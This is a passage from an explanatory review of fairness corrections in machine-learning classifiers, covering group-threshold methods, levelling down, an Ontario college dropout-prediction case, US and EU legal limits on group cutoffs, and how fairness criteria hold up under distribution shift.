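If ordinary scores were Bayes optimal, the new features could not help, because the best demographic parity predictor is already a threshold on the true probability within each group. The gains therefore suggest that ordinary training left some avoidable loss. The largest gain was on CelebA and the smallest on Adult, where it was well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.04). This pattern fits Cruz and Hardt's explanation for tabular data, except that COMPAS, which is also tabular, had a sizeable though noisy gain. The method covers demographic parity and some related criteria but not equalized odds, and developers have to choose it before training the model.

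### When a standard tool makes the gap wider

Cruz and Hardt tuned their models and fitted thresholds on large validation sets. Many developers will instead run a standard package with its default settings. In September 2026 Nithin Narla published *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, which applies the group-threshold tool from Fairlearn, a widely used package, to eight evaluations. They cover reoffending, income, law school data (twice), consumer loans, farm loans, medical care and school results. Narla used two or three models for each, which gave 21 combinations of model and domain.

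Narla measured disparity as the largest difference in positive prediction rates between any two groups. Under a demographic parity constraint, the disparity shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 0.2, and in 2 of the 3 where it started between 0.05 and 0.2. It grew in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. Narla concludes that developers should check how large the disparity is before correcting it.

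In those three near-fair cases, the difference rose only slightly, by 0.001, 0.011 and 0.022, and stayed well below 0.1, a common convention for an acceptable difference. The equalized odds constraint caused a larger increase in one farm loan model, raising its error-rate gap from 0.073 to 0.177.

The five failures among the high-disparity cases have other causes. The COMPAS test data include seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The rate for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%, so it differs by at least 45 points from a group whose rate is 45%. Four of the six COMPAS disparities that Narla reports before and after the constraint are multiples of one seventh (0.571, 0.714 twice and 0.857), as a comparison between these two groups would produce. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, the constraint narrowed the disparity in 13 of the 14 cases. For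 logistic regression on COMPAS, the disparity fell from 0.385 to 0.187, whereas with the small groups included it had risen from 0.545 to 0.714.

The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted school results. Narla had fitted the thresholds on the same records as the models, and the forest predicted all of those records correctly, so its training scores were a poor guide to its scores for new pupils. Thresholds fitted this way raised the disparity from 0.235 to 0.363. Holding out a quarter of the training data to fit the thresholds reduced it to 0.007. Holding data out also reversed the forest's failure on MEPS. The improvements were slightly smaller for logistic regression and boosted trees than without held-out data, since the models then had fewer records to learn from.

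Narla's accuracy losses need the same care, because the uncorrected models used the default threshold of 0.5, which suits plain accuracy, while Narla told the tool to maximise balanced accuracy. The losses ranged from under 1 to 15.9 percentage points, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate. The largest were on the law school data, where boosted trees lost 15.9 points and logistic regression lost 14.8. A random forest lost 1.0 point on the same data, for almost the same reduction in disparity.

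Choosing thresholds for balanced accuracy can by itself lower plain accuracy by many points. Suppose 90 of 100 students pass an exam. A model gives 80 of them a score of 0.95, and 76 of those pass. It gives the other 20 a score of 0.7, and 14 of those pass. At the default threshold, the model predicts a pass for everyone and is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Predicting failure for the 20 lower scorers raises balanced accuracy to 72% but lowers plain accuracy to 82%, an 8-point loss with no fairness constraint. Narla points out that separating this effect from the effect of the constraint would take an unconstrained model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy, which the study didn't include.

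On the consumer loan data, boosted trees predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. The constraint made the two rates almost equal, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, when only 20% actually defaulted.

Narla also simulated monitoring after deployment. At each check, the monitor adds any disparity above 0.11 to a running total, and it raises an alert once the total passes 0.1. A constant disparity of 0.15 adds 0.04 each time and triggers an alert at the third check. Nine of the 21 corrected models triggered an alert within two checks, because the constraint had never brought their disparity below 0.1. Narla then made each model's disparity drift 60% of the way back to its original level. Five more models triggered an alert within eight checks of the start of the drift,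 and seven never did. Because Narla fixed the size of the drift in advance, these counts show how the monitor responds but not how often real corrections wear off.

### Short lists

Some corrections appear to cost almost nothing. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of cases:

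- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, to 500 people at risk of being jailed
- inspections of 500 apartment buildings and similar properties in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 pupils in El Salvador at risk of dropping out
- help for 1,000 classroom fundraising projects on the website DonorsChoose (a hypothetical programme using real data)

Each model ranks the cases by risk, and the programme takes those at the top. The measure of accuracy is precision, the share of selected cases that turn out to be positive, and the fairness criterion is equal opportunity. Rodolfa and colleagues used one period's data to choose how many places each group gets, then tested that split on a later period.

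Without a correction, the true positive rate of the favoured group was between 1.5 and about 3.5 times that of the other group. The group-specific cutoffs largely removed this disparity. Precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four programmes, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In a first test on the Kansas data, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points across many models.

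A short list helps keep the loss in precision small, because actual positives are common on both sides of a cutoff near the top of a ranking. Suppose that equalising the rates moves 40 of 500 places from one group to the other. If the people who lose places have a 55% chance of being actual positives and those who gain them have a 50% chance, the list contains two fewer actual positives, and precision falls by 0.4 points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses for programmes that reach further down the list, or where a model predicts much worse for one group.

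Ratios can also make a small gap look large. El Salvador has about 300,000 pupils in each year's data, and a quarter of them drop out, so even a perfect list of 10,000 would include only 13% of the dropouts. If a list includes 6% of the dropouts in one group and 4% in another, the ratio is 1.5, but the true positive rates differ by 2 percentage points. That model would already be nearly fair by the measure Cruz and Hardt use.

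In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, the same team (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared other methods on the same four problems. Many of the six ways they tried of resampling the training data narrowed the disparity for the fundraising projects and the pupils, but none produced a fair model for the housing inspections or the mental health outreach. Choosing the fairest model from a large set removed the disparity for the fundraising projects but lost nearly half the precision. A constraint during training did little for three of the problems and made the disparity among pupils worse. That constraint equalises error rates at the model's usual threshold, but a short list uses a different cutoff. Only methods with separate cutoffs for each group worked every time. Adding separate cutoffs to the other methods also made those methods fairer, but the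 combinations were no more accurate than the cutoffs alone.

### Which figures are comparable

Two losses are comparable if they refer to the same data, criterion and remaining gap, and if the thresholds serve the same goal before and after the correction. Few published figures meet all these conditions. The table omits the hypervolumes from Sakata and Fukuchi because they can't be converted into points of accuracy. The last row repeats the earlier credit score result, where the loss is in the lender's profit.

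| Setting | Criterion | Loss | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five census tasks and MEPS (Cruz and Hardt) | Equalized odds, at every gap | No more than the best other method tested; total loss given as curves | Other methods on the same task |
| CelebA, two sets of attributes (Delaney and colleagues) | Equal opportunity, gap cut to 2 to 4 points | 0.9 points of accuracy | Other methods on the same images |
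| Twitter posts (Delaney and colleagues) | Equal opportunity, gap cut to 8.5 points | 1.3 points of accuracy | Other methods on the same posts, if the thresholds aim at accuracy |
| Law school data (Narla) | Demographic parity | 1.0 to 15.9 points of accuracy | Narla's other losses, with caution; includes the change of objective |
| MEPS (Narla) | Demographic parity | 7.1 to 13.3 points of accuracy | As above; not with Cruz and Hardt's MEPS result |
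| COMPAS and census income (Narla) | Demographic parity | At most 3.5 points of accuracy, with one slight gain | As above |
| Four public programmes (Rodolfa and colleagues) | Equal opportunity on a short list | Under 1 point of precision | Other methods on the same four problems |
| Credit scores (Hardt and colleagues) | Equal opportunity; equalized odds | 7.2%; 19.8% of maximum profit | Each other only |

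## Who bears the errors after a correction?

Most of the losses in that table are single figures for a whole population, so they don't show which group bears the extra errors. One lost point of accuracy might mean extra false alarms in the group the model used to serve badly, or missed illnesses in the group it used to serve well. In the earlier two-group example, equalized odds raised one group's error from 20% to 35% and changed nothing for the other. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off.

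### Equality at whose expense?

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard fairness methods level down by default. Its main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The paper gives no figures for this example, so suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop cancer, and the model sorts them like this.

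| Estimated risk | White patients (cancers) | Black patients (cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 85% | 80 (70) | 70 (60) |
| 67% | 15 (10) | none |
| 40% | none | 25 (10) |
| 10% | none | 100 (10) |
| Under 3% | 905 (20) | 805 (20) |

The clinic scans everyone the system flags. The next table compares four rules, counting a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as one mistake each.

| Rule | Cancers found, white | Cancers found, Black | Scans | Mistakes |
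|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone above 50% | 80 | 60 | 165 | 85 |
| Equal opportunity with the fewest mistakes | 70 | 70 | 175 | 95 |
| Find at least 70% in each group | 80 | 70 | 190 | 90 |
| Find at least 80% in each group | 80 | 80 | 290 | 170 |

Equal opportunity adds scans for the 25 Black patients at 40% risk, which finds ten more cancers, but it stops scanning the 15 white patients at 67% risk, which misses ten. Leaving out those white patients helps no Black patient. The third rule scans both sets of patients, so it finds ten more cancers than equal opportunity and makes five fewer mistakes, but it requires 15 more scans.

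A developer's software still picks the second rule because equal opportunity requires only that the two rates match, whatever their level. When set to keep as much accuracy as possible, the software reverses the decisions nearest the threshold, which usually moves the two groups' rates towards each other.

To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the beginner's example from Fairlearn, which applies Agarwal and colleagues' reduction to Adult. They allowed deeper decision trees and tried three criteria. Each time, the method raised the rate for the sex with the lower one and reduced it for the other. Reweighing did the same on German Credit in another toolkit, AIF360. Developers can easily miss this, because fairness reports tend to give the difference between two rates without the rates themselves.

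Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases. A college that can't afford to fund women's sport as lavishly as men's football has to cut something. In 2004 Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and campaigners for those couples welcomed it. Other cases look much worse. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them to everyone, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let it. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that fairness software lowers someone's rate without anyone having asked whether levelling down is acceptable in that case.

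### When every group does worse

The Black patients in the cancer example gained from the correction, but Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that correcting image classifiers often doesn't help the worse-served group. They trained networks to recognise facial attributes in CelebA, with sex as the protected attribute. They compared an ordinary network with the existing kinds of fairness method, including oversampling, fairness penalties and training against an adversary that tries to guess the person's sex. On average over 13 attributes, every existing method lowered accuracy for both sexes, and the gap shrank because the better-served sex lost more.

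When a large network makes almost no mistakes on its training images, as in Mao and colleagues' experiments, a fairness penalty has almost nothing to correct there. The gap between groups on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group. Anything that makes the network worse overall, such as noise in its training, tends to narrow that gap, and a network that guessed at random would satisfy equalized odds perfectly.

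Zietlow and colleagues instead tried to improve generalisation by using an image generator to create extra training faces, concentrating on whichever group was doing worst on held-out images. With 10,000 real images and results averaged over 32 attributes, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9% for the worse-served sex and from 89.4% to 89.6% overall. These gains are tiny, and the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected this method, even though it was the only one that helped the worse-served sex.

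The trade-off returned when they split people by outcome as well as sex and used 160,000 images. Accuracy in the worst of the four subgroups rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. They recommend reporting the error of the worst-served group and collecting more data from it where possible.

Thresholds can also make predictions less accurate for the worst-off group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) applied equalized odds thresholds to four American Community Survey tasks, mostly with logistic regression. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points for both the population and the worst-off combination of race and sex. Some of this loss comes from the correction changing how many people are labelled positive overall, which plain accuracy penalizes. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the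 worst-off combination.

These losses are compatible with Cruz and Hardt's finding that group thresholds match every other method at any given gap, because even the best available method can lose a lot of accuracy when the developer insists on a very small gap. Tomar also found that, of the cases where the correction narrowed a gap by race or by sex, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the original accuracy, so an auditor with that tolerance would have rejected nearly all of them.

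The correction also changed who was worst off. In cases where the gap by race or sex narrowed but some combination of the two got a worse result, the worst-off combination changed 73% of the time. Rerunning the uncorrected model with a new random seed changed it 58% of the time, so noise accounts for all but about 15 points of the 73%.

### Raising the worse-served group instead

Adjusting thresholds is also the obvious way to level up. The third and fourth rules in the cancer example use what Mittelstadt and colleagues call minimum rate constraints. The developer sets a minimum rate for each group and looks for the most accurate thresholds that meet it. The developer then has no reason to lower the better-served group's rate unless doing so improves accuracy.

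Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated this on Adult, where an ordinary classifier gives women far fewer favourable predictions than men. Setting a minimum rate for both sexes could raise women's rate to what demographic parity would give them, leave men's rate unchanged, and lose less accuracy than demographic parity did. Raising women's rate to match men's lost more accuracy. In general, levelling up loses more accuracy than ordinary methods do for the same remaining gap, because it only raises the worse-off group's rate, while ordinary methods also lower the better-off group's. Mittelstadt and colleagues drew these curves on training data, so the curves show how the method behaves but are little evidence of how well it carries over to new people.

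Delaney and colleagues built floors into their toolkit. In one example, a classifier of skin conditions must find at least 70% of the actual positives in every group. With only a floor, a group that starts at 85% can fall to 70% if that raises accuracy, so the toolkit has a second setting that stops any group's rate from falling.

The cancer example shows two drawbacks of this approach. Raising the floor from 70% to 80% takes 100 more scans to find ten more cancers, so 90 more Black patients have a scan they didn't need. That trade-off may be good for scans but would be poor for loans, where a false positive is a borrower who defaults. The second drawback appears when capacity is limited. If the clinic can scan only 175 people, it can't find 70 cancers among Black patients without dropping some white patients, whose loss then lets the clinic find more cancers among Black patients. *Resource-constrained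 Fairness* (2024) separates the loss forced by a fixed budget from the loss added by a badly chosen constraint.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) raises the more basic objection that "levelling up" doesn't specify which rate has to reach the floor. It could be the share of people selected, the true positive rate or something else, and a rule that raises one may lower another. Flagging every patient would satisfy any floor on the true positive rate. Somebody has to decide what counts as being well served, and making that decision was the whole difficulty at a college in Ontario.

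### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Colleges buy dropout predictions from vendors and use them to decide which new students advisers should contact early. McConvey and colleagues studied what a college can do about unequal errors when it can't inspect or retrain the vendor's model. A public college gave them 168,550 records of first-semester students. They couldn't run experiments on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type (boosted decision trees). Under the same restriction, they tested six post-hoc methods that adjusted the replica's calibrated scores. One of the six also used the college's own student data to build a second model. All the results come from 42,138 held-out records.

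"Positive" here means "predicted to succeed", the reverse of its usual meaning in screening. A false positive is a struggling student who is left off the advisers' lists, so nobody contacts them. A false negative is a student who would have been fine but takes up one of the adviser's scarce appointments and may feel labelled a failure.

Before any correction, the replica missed 56% of struggling international students and 44% of struggling domestic ones. Two of the methods changed little. A single retuned threshold altered 942 to 1,189 predictions, depending on the attribute, and separate models for each group altered at most 23. The other four methods did more.

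| Correction | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same success rate for every group | International | 98% → 50% | 56% → 9% | 8% → 56% |
| | Domestic | 92% → 63% | 44% → 16% | 24% → 53% |
| Flipping by bias score | Women | 97% → 99.8% | 56% → 84% | 12% → 4% |
| | Men | 93% → 99.5% | 41% → 73% | 23% → 9% |
| Correcting with a second model | International | 98% → 99% | 56% → 77% | 8% → 4% |
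| | Domestic | 92%, unchanged | 44%, unchanged | 24%, unchanged |
| Relabelling borderline cases | International | 98%, unchanged | 56% → 58% | 8%, unchanged |
| | Domestic | 92% → 88% | 44% → 38% | 24% → 29% |

The first method gives each group its own threshold so that half of every group gets a prediction of success. It cut true positive rates by about 0.3 to 0.5 in every large age, gender and residency group. The published rates imply that overall accuracy fell from 84% to 64%, and that accuracy for international students, whom the replica had classified best, fell from 90% to 56%. The system missed fewer struggling students, but only because it now flagged more than half of all students. McConvey and colleagues calculate that a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to assign each adviser about 100 students in the first weeks of term. They chose the 50% target themselves,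 and since about 74% of the students succeeded, no method could have met it without making many mistakes.

The second method scores each prediction by how much it seems to depend on group membership, then flips those above a cutoff. It narrowed the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 3.5 points to 0.3, and also narrowed the gap in false positive rates. But the published rates imply that about 3,400 of the 4,842 predictions it changed were for struggling students whom the system had flagged and now labelled as on track.

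A very small group probably caused this. McConvey and colleagues set the method to keep true positive rates within 5 percentage points of each other, and women and men already met that limit. Students recorded as "unknown gender" did not, because their rate was 67%. The test data included only 42 of them, 18 of whom had succeeded. Closing the gap for those 18 students seems to have meant that thousands of others no longer got a call from an adviser. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a similar problem with the tiny groups in COMPAS.

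The last two methods require one group to be designated as disadvantaged, and McConvey and colleagues' versions of both use the smallest group. International students were the smaller group, but the replica already predicted success for 92% of them and 76% of domestic students. Both methods therefore increased the number of favourable predictions for international students or reduced it for domestic students, and the 16-point gap grew to 20 points under one and 21 under the other. The method with a second model changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and roughly 580 of those students went on to struggle.

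McConvey and colleagues reran both methods with the "disadvantaged" label on the group with the lower rate of predicted success. Relabelling borderline cases now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%. The method with a second model changed nothing. Even the better label rests on the doubtful idea that a prediction of success is an advantage. If a flag brings help, international students were worse served from the start, because the replica overlooked more of those who needed it, and more "favourable" predictions made that worse.

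McConvey and colleagues call this pattern fairness theatre, in which the reported gaps narrow while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. Their evidence comes from one college and from a replica of the vendor's predictor, whose individual predictions may not match the original's. They simulated the corrections on old records, so they couldn't observe how advisers or students would have responded. The college's definition of failure includes students who transferred elsewhere or ran out of money. They implemented the six correction methods themselves, adapted two of them well beyond their original purpose, and didn't test Hardt and colleagues' correction. The exact rates therefore shouldn't be expected to hold at other colleges, but the mistake about group size could happen wherever software has to guess who is disadvantaged.

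### Is it legal to use someone's group?

Post-hoc corrections usually apply different cutoffs to different groups, which American employment law comes close to forbidding. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, to ban cutoff scores that differ by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also bans adjusting the scores themselves on those grounds, so an employer can't avoid the ban by raising one group's scores and then applying a common cutoff. The text refers to "employment related tests", which may leave room to argue over whether the ban covers a model that ranks CVs. Because of these restrictions, *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) proposes a correction that keeps a single cutoff for everyone.

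The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in credit on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Setting a higher bar for applicants of one race is therefore discrimination, even if the lender does so to equalise error rates. The Act doesn't adopt the 80% rule of thumb that employment regulators use, so meeting that ratio doesn't prove that a lender has complied.

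The Act did let lenders target disadvantaged groups explicitly through special purpose credit programmes. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements the Act, restricted these programmes. Its rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, also amends the provisions on discouraging applicants and on disparate impact, which means liability for a neutral practice that harms one group more. According to *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the rule bans or restricts targeting the programmes by race, sex or religion, and disparate impact no longer counts as a violation of the Act. The rule's effective date was 90 days after publication, in July 2026.

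Together, these changes give American lenders less legal reason to measure unequal error rates and fewer lawful ways to correct them with group cutoffs. The rules could change again, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the changes on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

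A correction needs both data on people's groups and permission to treat the groups differently, and European law handles the two separately. The rules on data became looser in 2026. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of especially sensitive information, which includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. An amendment to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, widened the legal basis for using such data to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment was in force by late July. It also postponed the duties on many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. High-risk systems include those that score people's credit or screen job applicants.

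The new provision, Article 4a, lets the provider of a high-risk system process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only as far as strictly necessary. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that, apart from this article and one other, the Act leaves the GDPR as it was. DLA Piper, another law firm, notes that the provider must meet all the listed safeguards. One is that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.

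Even if the lender has the data, equality law may prohibit separate cutoffs. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) compares group-specific thresholds to quotas, because they treat people with similar scores differently. In the *Abrahamsson* case, the EU's top court rejected a Swedish rule that preferred less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex for university posts. *The Neutrality Fallacy* concludes that most group-specific thresholds would probably be rejected too. If the score is a fair measure of merit, an employer could perhaps still use group membership to break a tie between equally qualified candidates. The lender's equalized odds correction goes far beyond a tie-break, since it refuses some older applicants who score 0.8 and approves some younger ones who score 0.3.

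## Does a correction hold for a new population?

Where the law allows group cutoffs, a developer chooses them using data from a particular population. A lender may then use its corrected model for the same task in another region, or a hospital may buy a model that its developer corrected elsewhere. Which non-discrimination criteria still hold depends on how the new population differs from the original one.

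### What survives each kind of change

The simplest case is a change in group sizes alone. Suppose a lender moves from a region where a quarter of applicants are younger to one where three quarters are, and the applicants within each age group are like those in the old region. Fairness criteria compare rates calculated separately for each group, so every criterion that held before still holds.

The thresholds may no longer be the most accurate, though. In the earlier two-group example, where the model predicted worse for group 1, equal opportunity allowed common true positive rates from 0.6 to 0.8. If group 1 is a quarter of the population, a rate of 0.8 gives the lowest error, 25.6%. If group 1 grows to three quarters, the same thresholds still satisfy equal opportunity but give an error of 36.9%, while a rate of 0.6 would give 33.1%.

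*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) instead defines fairness as stability when the mix of groups changes. Demographic parity is the clearest example. The overall approval rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the population, so it stays the same for every possible mix only if all the groups have the same rate, as demographic parity requires.

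Base rates may change within groups while the features of people with the same group and outcome keep the same distribution. In that case, the score distributions of repayers and of defaulters in each group also stay the same. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalized odds and equal opportunity therefore carry over exactly, even if group sizes also change.

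Demographic parity usually fails when base rates change. Suppose a corrected model has a false positive rate of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in both groups, and half of each group are actual positives. It approves 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45% of each group. If one group's base rate falls to 0.2, the model approves 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 36% of that group and still 45% of the other. The error rates remain equal, but the share of the affected group's approvals that go to actual positives falls from two thirds to one third. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a model that beats chance can satisfy demographic parity before and after such a shift only if the changes in the two groups cancel out.

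Error rates carry over only if repayers and defaulters look the same as before, and often they don't. In a recession, people with good payment records lose their jobs and default, so the typical defaulter has a better score than before and the false positive rate rises. If the recession hits one group harder, equalized odds fails. It can also fail when one group's incomes fall, even if the chance of repaying at each income is unchanged, because that group's typical repayer then has a lower score.

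Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give general conditions under which fairness gaps stay the same in a new population. Equalized odds gaps stay the same if the model's inputs have the same distribution in both populations among people with the same group and outcome. Demographic parity gaps stay the same if the inputs have the same distribution within each group, even if outcomes change. A recession that changes which of a lender's applicants repay, but not who applies, therefore leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged.

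| What changes | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Calibration within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Base rates, while people with the same group and outcome look the same | Holds | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Mix of features in a group, while the chance of a positive outcome for given features stays the same | Usually fails | Usually fails | Holds if scores are the true probabilities |
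| Chance of a positive outcome for given features, while the mix of features stays the same | Usually fails | Holds | Usually fails |
| Both the mix of features and that chance, in no particular pattern | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

### Limits on the damage

A developer who can roughly estimate how much the new population might differ can also calculate a limit on how much the gap could widen. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* that when only base rates change, each group adds to the demographic parity gap at most the change in its base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates. In the example above, that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 points, which is exactly how much the gap widened. The gap can widen more when the model is accurate, since a perfect model would have approved 50% of the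 group before the change and 20% after it.

When the mix of features changes instead, the bound is

$$\text{new gap} \le \text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\mathrm{Var}(w_g)}.$$

Here $\beta_g$ is the group's original approval rate, and $w_g$ is each kind of applicant's share of the group in the new population divided by its share in the original one. Suppose half of a group have good payment records and the lender approves exactly those people. In a new region, 70% of the group have good records. Then $w_g$ is 1.4 for people with good records and 0.6 for the rest, its variance is 0.16, and the bound on the change in approval rate is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.16} = 0.2$, or 20 percentage points. The approval rate rises from 50% to 70%, which is exactly the bound.

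*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) bounds how large a gap could become if everyone's features moved by up to a small distance, with group sizes and base rates unchanged. Only people near the decision boundary can cross it, so the gap can grow by at most the share of people near the boundary divided by the population share of the smaller group being compared. The bound is therefore weaker for smaller groups. For equal opportunity, the groups being compared are the actual positives in each group. If younger repayers are 2% of applicants and 0.2% of all applicants are near the boundary, the gap could grow by at most 10 points. If 1% are near it, the bound allows 50 points, which is too loose to be useful.

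### From one state to another

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used census data to train boosted trees to predict who earns more than $50,000 in one US state. They set group thresholds to achieve demographic parity by race in that state, then tested the model on the other 49. Both accuracy and the demographic parity gap varied substantially from state to state, and either could rise or fall.

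Time made less difference. Ding and colleagues also trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap hardly changed, with or without a correction. Averaging over the whole country may partly explain these small changes, because Chen and colleagues show that some state models trained on 2014 data became less accurate and less fair between men and women when applied to 2018 data.

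Chen and colleagues also tested their bounds on 1.6 million census records. Between states, features such as working hours and race differed far more than incomes did. Within states over time, incomes changed more than those features. The bound for changing base rates overestimated the change in the gap over time, but by less than a factor of ten. The bound for changing features, which they applied to differences between states, was informative only for some thresholds.

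A developer serving the whole country can correct one national model or a separate model for each state. Ding and colleagues tried both, and each brought the national gap between white and Black people below 1 point. The separate models were 80.2% accurate and the national model 79.2%. The correction reduced accuracy by about 2.5 points in both cases, so the separate models' advantage came from fitting them locally. A national correction guarantees equal rates only for the country as a whole, and individual states can still have gaps.

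### From one hospital to another

Schrouff and colleagues studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from two US states, where its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common than in the US data among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed. Because all of these changed at once, no fairness criterion was guaranteed to hold in the new population.

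Their second study tested a correction directly, using a model that predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained the model on 80% of 17,641 patients in general units at a Boston hospital and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They then applied it to 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. Adjusting the outputs for equalized odds across age groups left almost no gap in the general units but raised the gap in the cardiac units from 0.05 to 0.16.

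One likely reason is that the errors had a different pattern in the cardiac units. Before the correction, the model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other age groups in the general units, but better in the cardiac units. A correction that favours these patients would then widen the gap there.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training, resampling, group DRO and other methods, and tested them on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Several methods narrowed the gaps between subgroups in Boston with little loss of overall performance, and the networks with the best overall performance in Boston generally performed best overall elsewhere too.

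Fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute. In five, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak.

Using a predictor on a new population can widen the gap between groups because its errors may increase more for one group than another. One network, trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy patients, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

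Yang and colleagues also asked how a hospital should choose among networks when it has no data from the new site. Picking the network whose learned features revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original site. The comparison covered 42 settings, too few to produce p-values as small as the published ones, one of which is about $10^{-93}$. Those p-values probably come from resampled averages and overstate how certain the result is.

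### Training for a place without outcome data

A developer often has data from the new population but doesn't know the outcomes yet. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Che and colleagues, 2022) proposes a training method for this case.

A model's gap in error rates between groups is an average over the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a face classifier has no gap in daylight and a 20-point gap in poor light. If 90% of the training photographs are in daylight, the overall gap is 2 points. If only 10% are in daylight at the new site, it is 18 points. A developer who knows about the lighting can require equal error rates between groups in each kind of light, but this doesn't work if the original data contain no photographs in poor light.

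The method first has the model label the new photographs it is confident about. It then trains the model to give the same answer when a photograph is cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered, to imitate conditions missing from the original data. The model usually has fewer confident labels for the groups on which it performs worst, so the method gives those groups more weight.

An and colleagues tested this on two face datasets, predicting gender with race as the protected attribute. The gap in the table is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

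| Training | Original faces: accuracy, gap | New faces: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9%, 4.8 points | 74.5%, 9.9 points |
| With a fairness method | 93.2%, 2.4 points | 74.4%, 9.8 points |
| Fairness method and self-labelling | 96.6%, 2.2 points | 83.9%, 9.3 points |
| Fairness method and self-labelling balanced across groups | 96.1%, 2.6 points | 85.5%, 5.7 points |

The fairness method halved the gap on the original faces but did not narrow it on the new ones. Self-labelling improved accuracy, but the gap narrowed substantially only when the method balanced the groups. In a second test on census incomes, a model trained in California with the balanced method was fairer in most other states than one trained with the fairness method alone.

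The approach assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both populations. That is reasonable for photographs but not for loans, since the same applicant may be more likely to default in a region with fewer jobs. The approach also requires knowing which changes to an input leave the right answer unchanged, which is harder for a table of incomes and occupations than for an image.

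### What to measure again, and how much data it takes

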